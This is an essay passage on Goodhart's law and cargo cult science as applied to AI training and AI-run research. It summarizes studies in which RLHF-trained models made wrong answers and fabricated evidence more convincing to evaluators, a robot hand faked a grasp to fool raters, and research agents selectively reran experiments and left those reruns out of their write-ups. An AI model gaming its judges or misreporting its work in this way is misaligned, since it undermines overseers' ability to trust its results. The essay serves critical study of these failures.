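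The case against machine-learning research rests on firmer evidence. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues open *Position*, their 2024 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, with Feynman's address. They take from it the demand to report everything that might invalidate a result, and they list published findings that later work failed to confirm. Melis and colleagues found in 2018 that a standard older type of neural network, properly tuned, beat more recent ones. In a 2019 review, Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning was no better at clinical prediction than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

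Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, whose inventors know it far better than its rivals and have wide freedom in setting up the comparison. In a neutral comparison of methods for predicting survival, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could take almost any rank, depending on the choice of data sets, performance measure and way of combining the scores. A team that tries several set-ups and publishes the one its method wins has therefore selected partly for error, as in regressional Goodhart, even if it made up no data. Another team can discover this by rerunning the comparison, but researchers get little reward for doing so. Herrmann and colleagues blame general unawareness and the pressure to publish positive results, and say they don't believe that individuals acted deliberately. Their criticism therefore avoids the problem Higgs and Gelman saw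 in the label, which is that it turns criticism of methods into criticism of character.

### Yudkowsky's passwords and lab coats

Two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, come close to both ideas without naming either. *Science as Attire* (2007) is about people who say "because of evolution" the way someone might put on a lab coat. They sneer at creationists but would accept a film in which one mutation lets a character throw lightning bolts, which evolutionary theory rules out. Their belief in evolution identifies them with a group but doesn't lead them to rule anything out.

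In Yudkowsky's *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), a teacher asks why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the side facing away from the heat. Saying "I don't know" has no chance of earning a gold star, so a student offers "because of heat conduction?", a phrase the teacher has used during the school term. Someone who applied the theory of heat conduction would expect the near side to be warmer and would notice that something was odd.

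The password essay is the more useful of the two for thinking about AI because it includes a judge. The right words are normally a decent proxy for understanding, but the gold star gives students a reason to produce the words without the understanding. The student need not be deluded, as the islanders are in the popular version, and the teacher may never find out. LessWrong users seem to have noticed the connection to Goodhart's law early, since a 2010 post there, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, links to the essay.

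### Models and their users as the imitators

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies the cargo cult image to AI models and the people who talk to them. When a chatbot tells a teenager "I love you", she writes, the form is perfect but there is no one there who loves the teenager. She compares users to the islanders because they say "please" to get better answers, look for the setting that will put the model in the right "mood", and treat it as a social being even when they know better. She cites Nass and Moon, who found that people applied gender stereotypes to desktop computers.

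Schmer-Galunder retells the popular version as history, including bamboo control towers and appointed "air traffic controllers" who spoke into wooden radios. As the previous section explained, the reports from Melanesia give little support for this. The error matters more in a paper that recommends "thick description", an anthropological method that interprets what people do through the context that gives it meaning. Her account leaves out the islanders' ancestors, the missionaries and the colonial government, which are part of that context.

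The comparison with users is also weak. "Temperature", one of the settings she mentions, controls how random a model's output is. A user who thinks of it as mood misunderstands a setting that works, whereas the islanders' rituals have no effect on whether planes land. Wording can also change a model's answers, and anyone can test whether "please" does by asking the same question with and without it. The chatbot's "I love you" is harder to test, because no observation comparable to seeing that no planes land shows whether anyone is there behind the words. Schmer-Galunder treats the answer as obvious.

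Later in the paper, she explicitly connects the image to Goodhart's law. She argues that a cargo cult fails "because runways do not produce planes," not because it builds the wrong runway. She means that human values are bad targets for optimization, no matter how precisely someone specifies them.

This is half right about airfields, since runways don't produce planes but most planes need them. The Miyanmin airstrip worked because a mission had a reason to use it. *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, on Meaningness, draws the opposite moral, that the cargo will come if you create a good enough airport. That goes too far, since a perfect airport stays empty if nobody wants to fly there. Whether a better runway is worth building depends on what else is in place.

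As a claim about values, it is stronger than Goodhart's law can support. Schmer-Galunder says that an optimizer finds the most efficient path to its target, which is rarely the path that preserves what people cared about. If so, the target left something out, and a better one would leave out less, so this is a complaint about the wrong runway after all. She answers in a footnote that optimization pressure itself drives the objective and the value apart. That is plausible, but how far it drives them apart still depends on how good the proxy was.

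Schmer-Galunder also objects that optimization assumes more is always better, while a virtue such as courage lies in the right amount. But a designer can set the target in the middle of a range, as with a thermostat. Her example of friendship is more convincing. Someone who pursues a friendship for its social usefulness no longer has a friendship, and a better measure would not help, because the pursuit itself does the damage. This is a serious objection to companion chatbots that maximize affection. It applies much less to summarizing a document accurately, and she grants that optimization works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with a shorter route or a lower error rate.

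### When optimizing a proxy does harm

People often use proxies because the real goal is too complicated to measure, and a school wouldn't learn more about its pupils by ignoring their test scores. Selecting on a proxy can still be useful under regressional Goodhart. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, high scorers are better than average on the real goal, though by less than their scores suggest.

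Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximizing a proxy actually makes things worse. The model, which comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, has a goal that depends on several features of the world and a proxy that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited. In Neth's example the goal is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither can fall below zero, and the two must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from 3 of each, an optimizer might move like this:

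| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Optimizer trades beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the goal rises nearly to its maximum of 6.64 and then falls well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in their model, maximizing the proxy always drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources left there could go towards the proxy instead.

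Maximizing the proxy can still beat doing nothing. From a start of 2 of each, the goal rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if the world now has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and if losing that feature entirely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other features. The first starting point meets this condition, but the second, with 2 of each, does not. Where it holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually do harm. The condition seems easy to satisfy for anything as complicated as human welfare, but the result doesn't establish how soon the harm comes. In the table, for example, using the proxy and stopping at the second row would have worked very well.

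It is hard to know when to stop optimizing a proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on theorems about the gap between proxy and goal. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors in the proxy, optimization keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. To tell which case applies, developers would need to know how the errors are distributed, which requires the mathematical description of the goal that they lacked in the first place. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default, but this is a judgement, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

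Even if nobody can predict the breaking point, developers might notice when they pass it if they have a second measure. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues along these lines against a blanket rule of never training on a proxy for alignment. Some proxies are more useful for training, and others are more useful held back to check whether training worked. If the training score rises while the held-back measure falls, developers have a reason to stop. But the held-back measure becomes less reliable with use, because a team that keeps discarding models until one passes starts selecting for errors in that measure too, even if it never trains on it.

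## AI systems judged by how their work looks

Human approval is one of the main proxies chatbot developers use. In training from human feedback, people first compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they repeatedly adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Whether an answer is true affects its score only to the extent that the people comparing outputs can tell.

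Suppose a model is right a fraction c of the time, and the judges approve a fraction t of its correct answers and f of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then

A = ct + (1 − c)f.

Suppose an AI system answers correctly half the time, and raters approve 90 percent of its correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Its overall approval is 65 percent. Raising accuracy by ten points lifts approval to 70 percent. Making the wrong answers more convincing instead, so that raters approve 60 percent of them, lifts it to 75 percent. Training favours whichever change is easier to find. Once the wrong answers are more convincing, ten more points of accuracy add only three points of approval instead of five, so the incentive to be right weakens.

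### The robot hand and the camera

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The method could teach a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognize. When the task was to grasp a ball, the simulated hand instead moved between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

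Some of the hand's early movements happened to look like grasping from the camera's angle. People preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common, without the hand ever copying a grasp it had observed. Feynman's islanders get nothing for their effort, whereas the hand's movements won the approval that training rewarded. Only the judges were fooled, and a second camera would have shown them their mistake.

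### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

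For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from careful ratings of such arguments and the other from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is close to how the students had checked code in a pilot.

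| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely increased. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

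The students checking the programs put in no less effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, although training had never included those tests. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because made-up statistics supported it. Like Young's rats, which relied on the sound of the floor, the model succeeded by using a cue that the experimenters had not controlled.

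As a control, Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often. This indicates that the problem came from the choice of reward rather than from further training.

The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody can read 3,700 words properly in three minutes, so the reading results apply to hurried judges. Wen and colleagues answer that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous people who may spend a minute on it. The programming reward is harder to defend, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests is close to asking for programs that pass simple tests. However, that reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Both models were also small, with seven billion parameters each, and the study can't show how large the effect is in today's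 systems.

### Imitation, exploitation and plain error

Wen and colleagues use Goodhart's law to explain their result. They were right not to mention cargo cults, since the popular version of that story describes a different fault.

An AI system that imitates without understanding reproduces the features of good work without whatever made it good. It breaks down in unfamiliar cases, whoever is judging. A system that exploits a judge produces work that takes advantage of what that judge misses, so it would produce different work for a different judge. Plain errors, such as a wrong digit, have no such pattern and are as likely to spoil a good result as to make a bad one look better.

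The robot hand is a case of exploitation and, given the control, Wen and colleagues' models are too. Neither case requires an intention to deceive, so adversarial Goodhart is an imperfect label. That term describes an agent with other aims, and there is no evidence that the hand had any.

An investigator can rarely tell from a finished answer which fault produced it. They have to change the judge, as Wen and colleagues did, or read a record of how the work was done.

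### Agents that write up their own research

AI agents, models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, leave such records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous count that ignores how much its method slowed training.

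When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method's scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Feynman's remedy is to report all ten. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, which is the same fault Feynman found in the Wesson Oil advertisement.

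The reruns were not simple mistakes, since both models had noted in their logs that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, "exploitation" seems the right word, because the reruns' only purpose was to raise the score.

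In the second study, the agents behaved better but did no better science. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, and rejected both of the agents' papers with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

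The agents did well on several of Feynman's demands. One ran a rival method on the same training budget, as a fair control requires, and the comparison overturned the agent's main claim. Both agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results, with code to reproduce them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The researchers found no significant cherry-picking or similar abuse of statistics in the logs, though seven of eleven collaborators had predicted it before the experiment.

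The agents lacked judgement about evidence. They dropped ambitious ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One tried a handful of signals for detecting that a model's data had changed, and when these failed it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "proof by example". A negative result is informative only if the test could have found the effect. The agent's own automated reviewer had raised the same objection, but the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Feynman's standard of integrity requires researchers to disclose that an experiment is weak, which these agents largely did, but it doesn't cover how to design a better one.

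This is the closest of the AI cases here to cargo cult science, though Kirgis and colleagues never use the term. The agents produced the literature review, robustness checks and careful hedging of a scientific paper, but no worthwhile finding. They were told to deliver a paper and had no option to abstain, so some of the empty form came from the assignment. The researchers disagree over whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an early commitment that the agents couldn't undo.

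The grading has limits too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. There were only two questions, and the core team included people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team discloses all of this. The agents' automated reviewers also kept rejecting the drafts, so prejudice probably doesn't explain the graders' rejections.

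Sol appears in both studies. When Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two questions, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, but in Epoch's test it hid its reruns. One run of each isn't enough to show why it behaved differently. The most likely reason is that Epoch's task set a number to beat, and a rerun can beat a number by luck.

Newer models have appeared since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. But in November, Hong (2026) still found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

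### Feynman's address in a physics laboratory

In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) put Feynman's norms into an agent's working instructions. They cite his address once, as a source for how physicists record, verify and report their work, and do not use the story of the islanders. The first of their ten principles requires an agent to report weaknesses and negative results and never to manipulate a metric.

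Some researchers freeze the program that scores an AI agent's results before a project starts, so that the agent can't alter it and they don't have to rely on its good character. In one project, an agent tried to improve a neural network that reconstructs electric currents from magnetic maps. It first reproduced the published network's results, which is what Feynman had told the Cornell student to do with her rats. It then accepted a change only if the gain clearly exceeded the variation between random starting points, which guards against the kind of luck that Epoch's models exploited. The final network cut the error by about 33 percent.

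Another agent calibrated a magnetic resonance spectrometer from scratch and reached a scored measurement in 3.2 hours, a job that takes about ten hours of an expert's attention. The agent then claimed to have replicated its record precision. The claim failed a separate audit because the record was the best of ten runs at identical settings, so Reed and colleagues report both the median (1.47 hertz) and the best (0.97 hertz).

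A frozen score is still a proxy. In a search for pulse sequences that protect quantum states, the top scorer beat the published benchmark by a factor of 753 in the simulation that supplied the score. The researchers had kept a second measure in reserve, which added modest random disorder that the score didn't include, and on that measure the top scorer fell below the benchmark. A sequence with a lower score beat the benchmark in every condition they tried.

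The paper doesn't compare agents with and without these rules, so it can't show how much the rules contributed. Several of the designs exist only in simulation so far. But a calibrated spectrometer is a real result, like a plane landing in Feynman's parable. The group says that checking such work now takes researchers longer than the technical work.

### Work that a machine can check

In mathematics, checking can be automatic. According to 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, some of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. A confident tone or a familiar layout has no effect on the result. In the formula above, f is therefore zero, so a model can raise its approval only by being right more often. These proofs are the substance of mathematics,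 so the parable doesn't describe them, though people still have to decide which theorems are worth having.

Experiments in machine learning offer a weaker check, because scores are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have nonetheless beaten a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Prime Intellect ran a contest of this kind and found large differences between models in how carefully they handled noisy results. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, but faster training is a real improvement even if the method isn't new.

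Habits Feynman wanted can also appear where work is easy to check. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents shared a server of studies with code and data. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

Automated checkers are getting better at finding mistakes in work that only looks sound. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) studied AI-written evaluations of public policy. In July 2026 one model caught 99 percent of a set of single errors, whereas eighteen months earlier the best models had caught about 30 percent of the errors in a test of this kind. This weakens the case for expecting Wen and colleagues' result to persist, at least where developers give human judges such checkers.

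Finding an error is easier than judging whether a paper matters. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in the set-up can reverse an AI judge's verdict on novelty. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the automated reviews included many of the flaws that the experts found, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on that tool alone.

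The astronomer Natalie Hogg thinks the gap is permanent. In *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026), she argues that scientists may delegate computation because they can verify it, but not interpretation, which has no ground truth. She expects a "hollow" literature that readers gradually stop trusting. Part of her conclusion follows from her definition of research, which requires human input, so even a correct and useful interpretation by a machine wouldn't count as research. Interpretations also lead to predictions that later observations can contradict, but those observations may take years, and until then readers have little to judge by except how the paper looks.
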